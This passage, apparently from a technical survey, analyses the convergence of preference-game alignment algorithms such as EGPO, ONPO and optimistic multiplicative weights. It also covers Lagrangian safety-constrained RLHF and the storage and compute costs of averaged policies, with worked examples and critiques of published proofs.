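Published methods update the reference after a preset number of rounds, after a pass through the prompts, when the win rate plateaus, or with a moving average. None of these rules checks whether the current game is close to solved. A plateau is a particularly unreliable sign of this, because overfitting or a learning rate that has become too small can also cause one.

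A direct check is possible. At the solution of a stage, any two responses satisfy

P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π) = α · [log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′))]

Tiapkin and colleagues define the error of a stage by how far the policy is from satisfying a condition of this kind.

For a language model, the developer can sample pairs of responses, compute the right-hand side from the two sets of weights, and estimate the win rates with the preference model. Estimating one win rate to within about a percentage point takes roughly 2,500 comparisons, so the check takes too much compute to run every round but is practical before a reset. If the two sides differ by much more than the sampling noise, the stage needs more rounds. The opponent's responses must come from the current policy, because a stage that spirals outwards would pass a check against the frozen reference.

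## Using look-ahead updates, and the limits of the last iterate

Moving the reference removes the bias of a KL penalty, but each move requires solving another penalised game. Look-ahead updates counter the outward spiral with less computation, by using win rates against a forecast of the next policy instead of against the current policy. In the three-response game, this makes the last policy converge without a penalty, but the average policy often still has the better guarantee.

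### Extragradient: a trial step first

Extragradient estimates the next policy with a trial step, then starts again from the current policy and uses the win rates against the trial policy τ:

τ(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ τ))

Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, an ordinary step gives the trial policy, about (0.18, 0.48, 0.34). Against the trial policy, *a*, *b* and *c* win 41%, 43% and 64% of the time, compared with 39%, 46% and 64% against the starting policy. Updating the starting policy with the new win rates gives (0.18, 0.47, 0.35). The change is small, but it lowers the divergence from the equilibrium from 0.122 to 0.117, whereas the ordinary step raises it to 0.127.

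The same algebra as for magnetic mirror descent explains why:

KL(π⋆‖πₜ₊₁) = KL(π⋆‖πₜ) − KL(τ‖πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁‖τ) − η · (P(π⋆ ≻ τ) − ½) + ηE

Here E is the sum over responses of (πₜ₊₁(y) − τ(y)) · (P(y ≻ τ) − P(y ≻ πₜ)), which measures how wrong the forecast was. It is the only term that can raise the divergence. As before, d is the sum of absolute differences between two policies, and L is the largest margin. E is at most L · d(πₜ₊₁, τ) · d(τ, πₜ), and by Pinsker's inequality the two subtracted divergences add up to at least d(πₜ₊₁, τ) · d(τ, πₜ). The divergence therefore cannot rise if η is at most 1/L. The value of 1/L is 2.5 in this game and at least 2 in every preference game.

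### Optimism: extrapolating from the last round

Extragradient needs two sets of comparisons per round, one against the current policy and one against the trial policy. Optimistic multiplicative weights needs only one, because it assumes that win rates will keep changing as they did in the last round:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · (2uₜ(y) − uₜ₋₁(y)))

The exponent is the current margin plus its latest change. The table shows sixty rounds on the three-response game with η = 1. The averages in each row again cover all policies before that round.

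| Round | Policy (a, b, c) | Divergence from equilibrium | Gap of the current policy | Gap of the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.122 | 0.28 | – |
| 10 | (0.29, 0.15, 0.56) | 0.088 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 20 | (0.54, 0.21, 0.26) | 0.061 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 30 | (0.28, 0.41, 0.31) | 0.040 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 40 | (0.32, 0.21, 0.47) | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 50 | (0.45, 0.24, 0.31) | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
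| 60 | (0.32, 0.34, 0.34) | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, but it spirals inwards. Close to the equilibrium, each turn takes about 29 rounds and halves the remaining distance. Without optimism, the gap at round 60 was 0.57.

The average policy is better than the current one in every row. Its gap shrinks like 1/T, while the current policy's gap eventually shrinks by a constant factor per turn, so the current policy overtakes the average after roughly 200 rounds. The average is the better choice for runs that stop earlier.

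### EGPO: extragradient with a KL penalty

EGPO, the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds a fixed reference μ with penalty strength α to both steps:

τ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ τ))

The first line is INPO's update. With exact win rates and η at most 1/(α + 2N + 1) for N responses, each round of EGPO multiplies the last policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηα. In the three-response game with α = 0.1, this guarantees that the divergence halves within 49 rounds, compared with 12 for magnetic mirror descent. With α = 0.01, EGPO has the faster guarantee, at 486 rounds compared with 1,110, because its step size does not have to shrink along with the penalty.

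The step size has to shrink as the number of responses, N, grows. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the divergence is guaranteed to halve only after about 139,000 rounds. This dependence on N probably comes from the proof method, since the argument above for extragradient without a penalty doesn't depend on N.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the original game. They start from a uniform reference and set α = ε/(4 log N), where ε is the gap they want to reach. An opponent's divergence from a uniform reference is at most log N, so the regularised equilibrium has a gap of at most ε/2, leaving the other ε/2 for error from incomplete convergence. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/(ηε). Their comparison table lists this as 1/ε, omitting the factor of about 2N from the step size.

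Noise adds a floor of 4σ² log(3N)/α to the divergence bound, where σ is the size of the error in each win rate. If every win rate comes from a single comparison, σ is 0.5 and the floor for three responses (N = 3) with α = 0.1 is 22, far above the starting divergence. Lowering the floor to 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per response for each of the two steps.

### How one gradient step gives the exact update

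Most of the preference methods discussed so far train a network almost to completion in every round. EGPO avoids this because each of its steps equals a single gradient step on a loss of the IPO type. For an opponent ν, define the error of a response as

e(y) = log π(y) − log μ(y) − P(y ≻ ν)/α

The loss is the average of (e(y) − e(y′))² over pairs drawn uniformly from all N responses. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, and ē is the mean error. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of y is then (4/N) · (e(y) − ē). A gradient step of size ηαN/4 subtracts ηα · e(y) from the score, up to a constant that rescaling removes, so the new log-probability is

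(1 − ηα) · log π(y) + ηα · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ ν) + constant

This is exactly EGPO's update. Setting ν = πₜ gives the trial policy, and ν = τ gives the next policy. Both gradient steps start from πₜ and treat the opponent as fixed. Individual preference labels can replace the win rates without changing the expected gradient.

For a language model, the equivalence is only approximate. A gradient step changes shared weights, so it also affects responses outside the batch. Uniform sampling would also produce almost only meaningless strings of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position.

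### EGPO's results on a language model

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes through a set of safety prompts, with a second Gemma-2-2B as the preference model. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints that did best against the starting model, then compared the checkpoints in pairs.

| Method | Best win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|
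| Online IPO (mirror descent) | 72.8% | 56–58% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 51–53% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |

EGPO won every comparison, though only narrowly against MPO. The same preference model trained the policies, selected the checkpoints and judged the final comparisons, so part of EGPO's lead could come from fitting that model's mistakes better. The experiment also doesn't test the last iterate, because EGPO's selected checkpoints came from the fifth and eighth passes.

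MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model, a pattern Zhou and colleagues describe as non-transitive. All the trained methods and the starting model still fall into one consistent order, with EGPO at the top, so there is no cycle. Such a pattern can occur even if every response has a single score, because a policy's win rate is an average over many responses and prompts.

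### ONPO: optimism for language models

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONPO, which applies the two updates of Nash Mirror Descent to the language model itself instead of a list of candidate responses. The first updates an auxiliary policy with the latest win rates, and the second applies the same win rates again as a forecast. Together they amount to optimistic multiplicative weights. In practice, ONPO replaces each update with a regression on pairs, as in iterative IPO. Both regressions use the same batch of comparisons, but the network has to train twice per round.

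The theorem bounds the gap of the average policy by 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any policy from the starting one. This constant looks too small, because the usual regret argument gives 4D/T with the step size of ½ that the theorem prescribes when D is above ¼. The 1/T rate is unaffected, and it is a large improvement. For three responses and a uniform start, the corrected bound guarantees a gap of 0.05 after 88 rounds, compared with 880 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

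ONPO returns the last policy, which this theorem doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues say they do this because it is common practice in online training. They tested ONPO with two starting models, using a preference model that compares responses directly.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
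| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the better bound on the duality gap, but the experiment can't establish this because both benchmarks use fixed opponents and so don't measure the gap. On Mistral, they also varied the step size η between 67 and 200, at least 130 times the largest the theorem allows.

### Linear convergence without a penalty

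The strongest positive result for the last policy is a theorem that Chen and colleagues published in December 2025. They assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability and that ηL is below ½, which allows step sizes up to 1.25 in the three-response game. Under these assumptions, the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate after a burn-in period. If there are several equilibria, it converges to the one closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. With a uniform start, this is the equilibrium with the most even probabilities.

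The burn-in exists because a response in the equilibrium's support can become extremely rare during training. Multiplicative weights can raise its log-probability by only about η times its margin per round. With η = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, a response whose probability has fallen to e⁻⁵⁰ takes about 5,000 rounds to recover.

Let ε be the smallest equilibrium probability. The bound on the burn-in contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies that factor by a million. After the burn-in, the number of rounds needed to halve the bound grows like 1/ε³. These bounds are much better than those in an earlier analysis by Wei and others, which had terms that grow exponentially in 1/ε. Chen and colleagues believe that their own bounds are still loose.

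The full-support assumption also makes COMAL's theorem hard to apply to language models, because it implies that even gibberish would win half its comparisons against the equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves, without this assumption, that with a small enough constant step the last iterate converges to a solution of any smooth problem in which one player's loss is convex and the other's payoff is concave. This class includes preference games. Convergence alone does not bound the number of rounds, and the paper notes that this algorithm's speed is hard to judge because the policy may slow down either because it is near a solution or merely because some probabilities are close to zero.

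Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same random games as MPO and ONPO, with 10 responses (tabular policies) or 100 (small neural networks). They built most of these games so that particular policies would be equilibria, so the assumption usually held. In every tabular game, the gap of the last policy fell at a linear rate. With neural networks, the algorithm still did better than the alternatives, while methods with a KL penalty levelled off at a gap set by the penalty.

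ONPO failed to converge in these games, but Chen and colleagues' version, which has the same update when computed exactly, did converge. Their version used single gradient steps on EGPO's IPO-type loss, with the current policy as the reference. This is good evidence that approximating the inner problem badly can prevent convergence even when the exact algorithm would converge. The nested methods also took three to ten times as long to run.

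Chen and colleagues did not test the algorithm on a language model because, they say, they lacked the computing resources. A hundred responses are also too few to show what happens when the equilibrium includes responses with tiny probabilities.

### A small game in which the last policy stays bad

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) shows that such probabilities can delay convergence for an arbitrarily long time. The paper's game has two players with only two actions each. The row player pays the column player the amount in the table, where δ is a small positive number.

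| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the equilibrium, the row player chooses row 2 with probability δ/(1 + δ), and the column player mixes the two columns almost equally. Optimistic multiplicative weights starts with even probabilities and goes through three stages:

1. Column 2 initially earns more, so the column player moves towards it. The row player responds by moving towards row 1.
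2. Once row 1 is almost certain, column 1 becomes the better column, but by at most δ per round. The column player therefore returns very slowly. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, moving from odds of one to two back to even odds takes about 700 rounds. All this time, row 1 keeps building up its lead over row 2.
3. When the column player reaches its equilibrium probability, row 1 stops being the better row. Its accumulated lead is now so large that the row player keeps choosing it for about as long again, and the column player overshoots.

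After a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ, the duality gap is still above a constant that does not depend on δ. The cycles eventually shrink, but this takes longer when δ is smaller. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 2 fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and Cai and colleagues needed 1,000-digit arithmetic to track it.

The example carries over to preference games. Let each of four responses be a pair (i, j) of a row and a column of the payment table A. If (i, j) beats (i′, j′) with probability ½ + ½ · (A(i′, j) − A(i, j′)), the algorithm follows the same path as it does in the two-player game when run there with half the step size, and the duality gap is the same.

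Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the delay by updating the probabilities directly and projecting them back to valid values. When the projection caps the probability of row 1 at one, it discards any further lead, so the row player reacts as soon as row 2 becomes better. Cai and colleagues call this property forgetfulness. It is hard to reproduce in a language model because the projection has to act on the probabilities of all possible responses.

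A smaller step size does not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues' theorem covers every sufficiently small constant step size, and they conjecture that it extends to shrinking step sizes, because slower movement leaves the players stuck for longer.

The low probability of individual responses does not by itself mean that a language model would take astronomically long to converge. If annotators treat two phrasings identically, multiplicative weights keeps the ratio of their probabilities fixed, so together they behave like one response. The difficult case is a rare response that wins or loses against different opponents than the common ones do.

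### Good iterates that are hard to find

In a 2025 follow-up, Cai and colleagues asked whether the run at least contains good policies. For two-player games with two actions each and a fully mixed equilibrium, they prove that the best iterate's gap shrinks as T^(−1/6), with a constant that does not depend on δ. When δ is small, this follows because an early iterate always has a gap of order δ. When δ is larger, they use a separate bound of order T^(−1/4) · δ^(−1/2) on the mean gap. The two bounds are equal at δ = T^(−1/6), which is the worst case.

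This rate is very slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. Extending it to larger games is an open problem.

A randomly chosen iterate has no comparable guarantee. In the hard game, a block of about 1/δ bad rounds ends by round (1/δ) · log(1/δ) at the latest, up to constants, so bad rounds can make up about 1/log T of the run. This means no uniform bound on the mean gap can shrink faster than 1/log T, and halving a bound of that form takes the square of the number of rounds. A developer who wants a single checkpoint from such a run has to search for a good one.

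### Why the bounds do not contradict each other

In the earlier terms, Chen and colleagues' linear rate is universal but not uniform, because the length of the burn-in depends on the game. They fix a game and let the number of rounds grow, whereas the lower bounds come from fixing the number of rounds and then choosing a game that is hard for a run of that length. If the developer plans 10,000 rounds, some game with a very small δ will still be in its burn-in at the end, though it would converge at a linear rate if training continued for long enough.

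Extragradient and optimistic gradient descent-ascent have uniform last-iterate rates, but these are slower than the rates for their averages. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (2020) showed this for smooth convex-concave problems. The average's gap shrinks like 1/T, but the last iterate's gap cannot shrink faster than 1/√T in the worst case. Later work proved that the last iterates of both algorithms achieve the 1/√T rate. Reducing the gap tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as many rounds for the last iterate, compared with ten times as many for the average.

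The table collects the rates for exact updates in games with N responses or actions. It leaves out constant factors.

| Algorithm | Policy covered | Rate in the original game | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | average | √(log N / T) | step tuned to T |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, including exact ONPO | average | log N / T | none |
| Same | last | linear after a burn-in | full-support equilibrium; constants depend on the game |
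| Same | last | no uniform rate | fails even with two actions per player |
| Same | random iterate | no uniform rate faster than 1/log T | same games |
| Same | best iterate | T^(−1/6) | two actions per player, fully mixed equilibrium |
| Extragradient and optimistic gradient | average | 1/T | constants grow with N |
| Same | last | 1/√T | constants grow with N |
| EGPO | last | N/T, up to logarithms | penalty tuned to the target gap |

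Published tables differ from this one, and from each other, in two places. Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list ONPO as converging only on average. Zhang and colleagues prove only this in the ONPO paper, but Chen and colleagues' own theorem also covers ONPO because their algorithm is the same. The entry therefore matches the ONPO paper but understates what has been proved about the algorithm.

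For MPO, Zhou and colleagues' table lists convergence to the original equilibrium without a rate, while Chen and colleagues' table lists a last-iterate rate of 1/δ² rounds for a gap of δ. Wang and colleagues prove convergence only in the limit for a moving reference, so Zhou and colleagues' entry is right for the published method. Chen and colleagues' entry is plausible for a fixed reference with a penalty α proportional to δ, because magnetic mirror descent needs a number of rounds that grows like 1/α².

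### Playing the average itself

A last iterate can match the average's rate if the algorithm plays its running average. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, call this reduction A2L. An inner algorithm produces policies x₁, x₂ and so on, but the player never plays them directly. In round t it does the following:

1. Play the average x̄ₜ of the inner policies so far.
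2. Observe the win rate ūₜ(y) of each response against the opponent's average.
3. Recover the win rate against the opponent's latest inner policy, uₜ(y) = t · ūₜ(y) − (u₁(y) + … + uₜ₋₁(y)).
4. Pass uₜ to the inner algorithm.

The third step works because win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities. In the three-response game, if *c* wins 64.0% of the time against the first policy and 63.9% against the average of the first two, its win rate against the second must be 2 × 63.9 − 64.0 = 63.8%. The inner algorithm therefore receives the same information it would have received by playing its own policies, so the policy played is always the average of those policies. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the inner algorithm, the last policy's gap is at most of order (log N)/T, even in games where the ordinary last iterate is bad for a long time.

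This guarantee is any-time, meaning it holds at every round. Cai and colleagues require this because an algorithm could otherwise achieve last-iterate convergence trivially, by running for T − 1 rounds and then outputting the average as its final policy. EGPO's guarantee for the original game is not any-time, since the developer must choose the penalty in advance. If training continues past the planned end, the policy settles at the regularised equilibrium instead of improving further. Gradually reducing the penalty gives an any-time guarantee, but the best known rate for that approach is only about T^(−1/4).

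The distinction matters if training may stop early or if users interact with intermediate policies, but it matters little to a developer who fixes the length of the run and releases one model at the end.

A2L is also sensitive to noise, because recovering uₜ multiplies the observed win rates by t. If each observed win rate has an independent error of one percentage point, the recovered value at round 100 has an error of about 140 points. When players see only the payoff of the action they took, Cai and colleagues hold the policy fixed in round t for a number of plays proportional to t⁴. The gap then shrinks more slowly, at a rate of about T^(−1/5), where T is the total number of plays, so halving it takes about 32 times as many plays.

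Using A2L to train a language model would require representing the average policy in every round, either by drawing from all the stored checkpoints or by distilling them again. Any distillation error would be multiplied by t in the recovered win rates. A2L is more useful for independent players who can't see each other's policies. A developer controls both copies of the model, so it is simpler to run optimistic multiplicative weights directly and build the average once, at the end.

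## Training under constraints such as safety limits

A safety limit can change the policy's training objective over time even when the reward is fixed, because the standard method adjusts the penalty for harm after every policy update. The policy can then alternate between exceeding the limit and staying within it, while the average policy meets it.

### The policy and the multiplier

Suppose one model scores the helpfulness of each response, r(y), and another scores its harm, c(y). The developer wants the most helpful policy whose expected cost is at most d. Write v(π) = Σ π(y) c(y) − d for the excess over the limit. The Lagrangian combines the two aims:

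L(π, λ) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖μ) − λ · v(π)

The policy maximises L, and the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, minimises it. For any fixed λ this is ordinary training on the reward r(y) − λc(y). The difficulty is that the developer doesn't know the right λ in advance, so the usual method alternates two steps. It updates the policy with the current multiplier, then sets

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + κ · v(πₜ₊₁))

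where κ is the multiplier's step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the cost model gave harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Three cycles of data collection and training made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful, according to human evaluators. More recently, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) added multipliers to GRPO, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) capped the multiplier.

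### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. A detailed answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and a cautious answer has reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.3, so the model may give the detailed answer at most 30% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.3), where p is the probability of the detailed answer. The solution is p = 0.3 with λ = 1, where the cost penalty exactly cancels the extra reward.

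The table shows the alternating updates starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, with both step sizes equal to 1. The policy update uses multiplicative weights, which adds 1 − λ to the log-odds of the detailed answer. The average covers the policies from round 1 onwards.

| Round | Detailed answers | Multiplier | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 66% | 1.19 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.73 | 55% |
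| 9 | 6% | 0.97 | 35% |
| 13 | 22% | 0.26 | 28% |
| 17 | 66% | 1.26 | 34% |

Until it hits zero, the multiplier is its starting value plus κ times the total of past excesses. It therefore rises while the policy is over the limit and peaks just as the policy returns to it. The high penalty then drives the policy far below the limit, to 6%. By the time the policy climbs back to 30%, the multiplier is near its lowest point and can't stop the next violation. Each cycle takes about 15 rounds, and the policy is over the limit in about six of them.

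A KL penalty dampens this cycle. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy at p = 0.3, each turn near the solution is about a third smaller than the last. But delays can cancel the damping. If the multiplier is updated from the previous round's policy instead of the new one, the policy and multiplier spiral outwards unless κ · p(1 − p) < β, which here requires a multiplier step below 0.24. Dai and colleagues expected the multiplier to reflect changes in harm quickly, but they estimated the cost with a moving average, which adds a delay.

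### What it means for the average to meet the limit

Adding up the multiplier updates gives a simple guarantee. Each update raises λ by at least κ · v(πₜ), and expected cost is linear in the response probabilities, so after T rounds

excess of the average policy ≤ (λ_T − λ₀)/(κT)

As long as the multiplier λ stays bounded, the average policy's excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. In the example, λ stays below 1.75, so after 100 rounds the average policy gives the detailed answer at most about 31.3% of the time, although the current policy still swings between 6% and 66%. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) summarise the full theorems as guaranteeing that the average policy comes within ε of both the best reward and every limit.

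Lu and colleagues object that such a guarantee holds only on average over randomly drawn checkpoints, and that any single checkpoint may violate the limit badly. This objection is decisive for a developer who releases one checkpoint. In the example, a developer who stops at a random round has about a 40% chance of releasing a policy that exceeds the limit.

The objection is weaker if the server draws a new checkpoint for every response, because the limit was already on an expected cost and each response has the same chance of being harmful as under a single policy with p = 0.3. Mixing checkpoints differs from using a single policy when one checkpoint serves a whole conversation. Suppose the server uses the round-2 checkpoint for just under 40% of conversations and the round-9 checkpoint for the rest, so that 30% of answers overall are detailed. About 5% of five-reply conversations would then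 consist entirely of detailed answers, compared with 0.2% under a single policy with p = 0.3.

Without a KL penalty, choosing the best mixture of checkpoints is a linear programme. With one constraint, some optimal solution uses at most two checkpoints, so the developer doesn't need to mix every checkpoint from the run. The developer would need accurate estimates of each checkpoint's reward and cost to choose them.

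Even a single policy that meets the limit can produce harmful responses. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but limited the mean cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every possible response. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +15, the mean is −0.3, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is seriously harmful. Very safe responses to some prompts can likewise offset harmful responses to others.

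Some later methods strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee on the probability that the trained model satisfies the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean.

### The optimistic primal-dual method

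Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply look-ahead updates to both the policy and the multiplier. The algorithm keeps an actual pair, π̂ₜ and λ̂ₜ, and a predicted pair, πₜ and λₜ. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the policy by updating π̂ₜ with the previous predicted multiplier, λₜ₋₁.
2. Predict the multiplier by updating λ̂ₜ with the excess of the previous predicted policy, πₜ₋₁.
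3. Go back to π̂ₜ and update it with the new predicted multiplier, λₜ.
4. Go back to λ̂ₜ and update it with the excess of the new predicted policy, πₜ.

The last two steps produce the next actual pair:

π̂ₜ₊₁ maximises L(π, λₜ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π̂ₜ)

λ̂ₜ₊₁ = max(0, λ̂ₜ + κ · v(πₜ))

The penalty thus responds to the harm that the algorithm expects after the next update.

The main theorem applies when the policy can be any distribution, updates are exact, there is a KL penalty, and at least one policy is strictly inside the limit. Under these conditions, KL(π⋆‖π̂ₜ) + (λ⋆ − λ̂ₜ)² converges to zero at a linear rate, where π⋆ and λ⋆ are the solution.

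That rate cannot be right in general. Suppose every response is safe by the same small margin s. The correct multiplier is then zero, and λ̂ falls by κs each round whatever the policy does, rather than by a constant factor. A smaller margin makes this decrease arbitrarily slow, but the factor in the theorem doesn't depend on s. The error comes from a lemma that gives a lower bound on the squared length of the sum of three vectors, a, b and c. The lemma is false for the constants used in the proof. For example, if b = 0 and c = −a, the sum is zero but the lower bound is positive.

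The proof still shows that the last policy converges to the solution, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. The inequalities before the faulty step are sound, and summing them over all rounds shows that β · Σ KL(π⋆‖π̂ₜ) is finite, so the individual divergences must shrink to zero.

When the policy is a neural network, Li and colleagues state that the last policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution. Its size depends on the error in each update divided by the smallest probability of any response. A language model has more than 10^510 possible responses, so the smallest probability is below 10^-510 and the bound is too large to be informative. The proof also reuses the faulty lemma and treats the set of policies a network can represent as convex, which it generally isn't.

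### Experiments with optimism

Li and colleagues tested the method on the two-response problem above, with β = 0.05, a reference policy at p = 0.3 and step sizes of 0.6. The optimistic method converged and the standard one did not. However, their multiplier step was well above 0.24, where updates that use the previous round's policy become unstable. With a smaller step, the standard method would also have converged near the solution. The test therefore shows that the optimistic method converges with larger steps, but not that it is necessary for convergence.

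Their simpler language-model version trains the policy with ordinary PPO-style updates and applies optimism only to the multiplier, replacing the latest excess vₜ with 2vₜ − vₜ₋₁. Over many rounds, these terms add up to the total excess so far, with the latest excess counted twice, so the multiplier reacts to current harm as well as accumulated harm. Engineers call this proportional-integral control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that adds proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier for the same purpose. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, applying the correction directly to λ lowers the second peak from 66% to 37%.

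In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on helpfulness and safety, while the standard version became less safe. The result is encouraging for developers who can't tune the multiplier carefully. But the experiment scored the policies with the same two models used to train them, and it didn't test the standard method at a step size that suited it.

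### Last-iterate rates with one update per round

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), Ding, Wei and colleagues had already proved a linear last-iterate convergence rate for an optimistic method in Markov decision processes. Lu and colleagues point out that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded, and that the proof covers only one constraint.

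Their own method uses damping instead of optimism. It adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and shrinks the multiplier slightly towards zero each round, so old violations gradually lose their influence. It also handles several constraints. With one policy update per round, the number of policy gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁵, ignoring logarithms. Solving the first round's policy problem accurately improves this to 1/ε^3.5. With K policy updates per round, the exponent becomes 2 + 3/2^K, which approaches 2 as each round comes closer to fully solving its problem.

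Halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations when the exponent is 3.5, and four times as many when it is 2. The main results cover tabular policies, and an extension covers policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. Neither covers deep networks.

### Fixing the multiplier before training

If the developer can find the right multiplier first, the target stops moving and neither averaging nor optimism is needed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this by substituting the known optimal policy for each λ into the Lagrangian. For one prompt this leaves a function of λ alone:

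D(λ) = β · log Σ μ(y) · exp((r(y) − λ(c(y) − d))/β)

The best multiplier λ minimises the average of D over prompts. This average is convex, and the developer can estimate it by scoring responses sampled from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues illustrated the search with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and gradient descent converged quickly. The developer then trains the final policy in one ordinary run with the reward r(y) − λc(y).

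A small error in the multiplier can change the policy a lot. In the two-response problem with β = 0.05, the correct value of 1 gives 30% detailed answers, but 0.95 gives 54% and 1.05 gives 14%. Huang and colleagues' formula also assumes that training can reach any distribution. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, add that the analysis requires the best policy to satisfy the limit under the learned cost model, which is hard to check.

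A developer can correct the multiplier by measuring the trained policy's cost and training again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, alternating policy optimisation with multiplier updates. They prove that the method can find an optimal policy up to a gap that depends on what the network can represent. The drawback is nested optimisation, since each new multiplier requires more policy training.

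In one version of this approach, Lu and colleagues average the multipliers over the run and train a final policy with the averages. This requires storing only one number per constraint instead of a set of checkpoints. The method relies on the entropy bonus, because without a regularising term, more than one policy may be optimal under the correct multiplier. In the two-response example with λ = 1 and no KL penalty, for instance, every value of p scores the same.

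Other methods avoid learning a multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and *L3Ms* (2024) uses a logarithmic barrier, which penalises the policy more heavily as it approaches the limit. A very sharp barrier makes training unstable, so *L3Ms* starts with a gentle one and sharpens it in stages.

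## Counting storage, memory and compute

Papers on preference games usually rule out the average policy because of the resources it requires. Zhou and colleagues call it prohibitive to store all the past models and run a forward pass (one evaluation of the network) through each, and Chen and colleagues write of "an enormous storage and computation overhead". This objection combines four resource requirements, but few uses of an average policy involve all four: disk space, accelerator memory while serving, computation per generated token, and computation to find the probability of a given response.

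### A cost model

At two bytes per parameter, a network with P parameters takes up 2P bytes, so a checkpoint is 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 140 GB for one with 70 billion. A forward pass takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token, plus some for attention to earlier tokens. The estimates below leave out the attention operations.

In the table, T is the number of policies in the average, S the size of a checkpoint, A the size of a LoRA adapter, and k the number of adapters in accelerator memory at once. The last two columns count forward passes per token.

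| Method | Disk | Accelerator memory for weights | To generate | To score a given response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last policy | S | S | 1 | 1 |
| Moving average of weights | S | S | 1 | 1 |
| Full checkpoints, one drawn per response | TS | S to TS | 1 | T |
| Full checkpoints, mixing tokens | TS | TS | T | T |
| Adapters, one drawn per response | S + TA | S + kA | 1, plus under 1% | T |
| Adapters, mixing tokens | S + TA | S + TA | T | T |
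| Distilled model | S | S | 1 | 1 |

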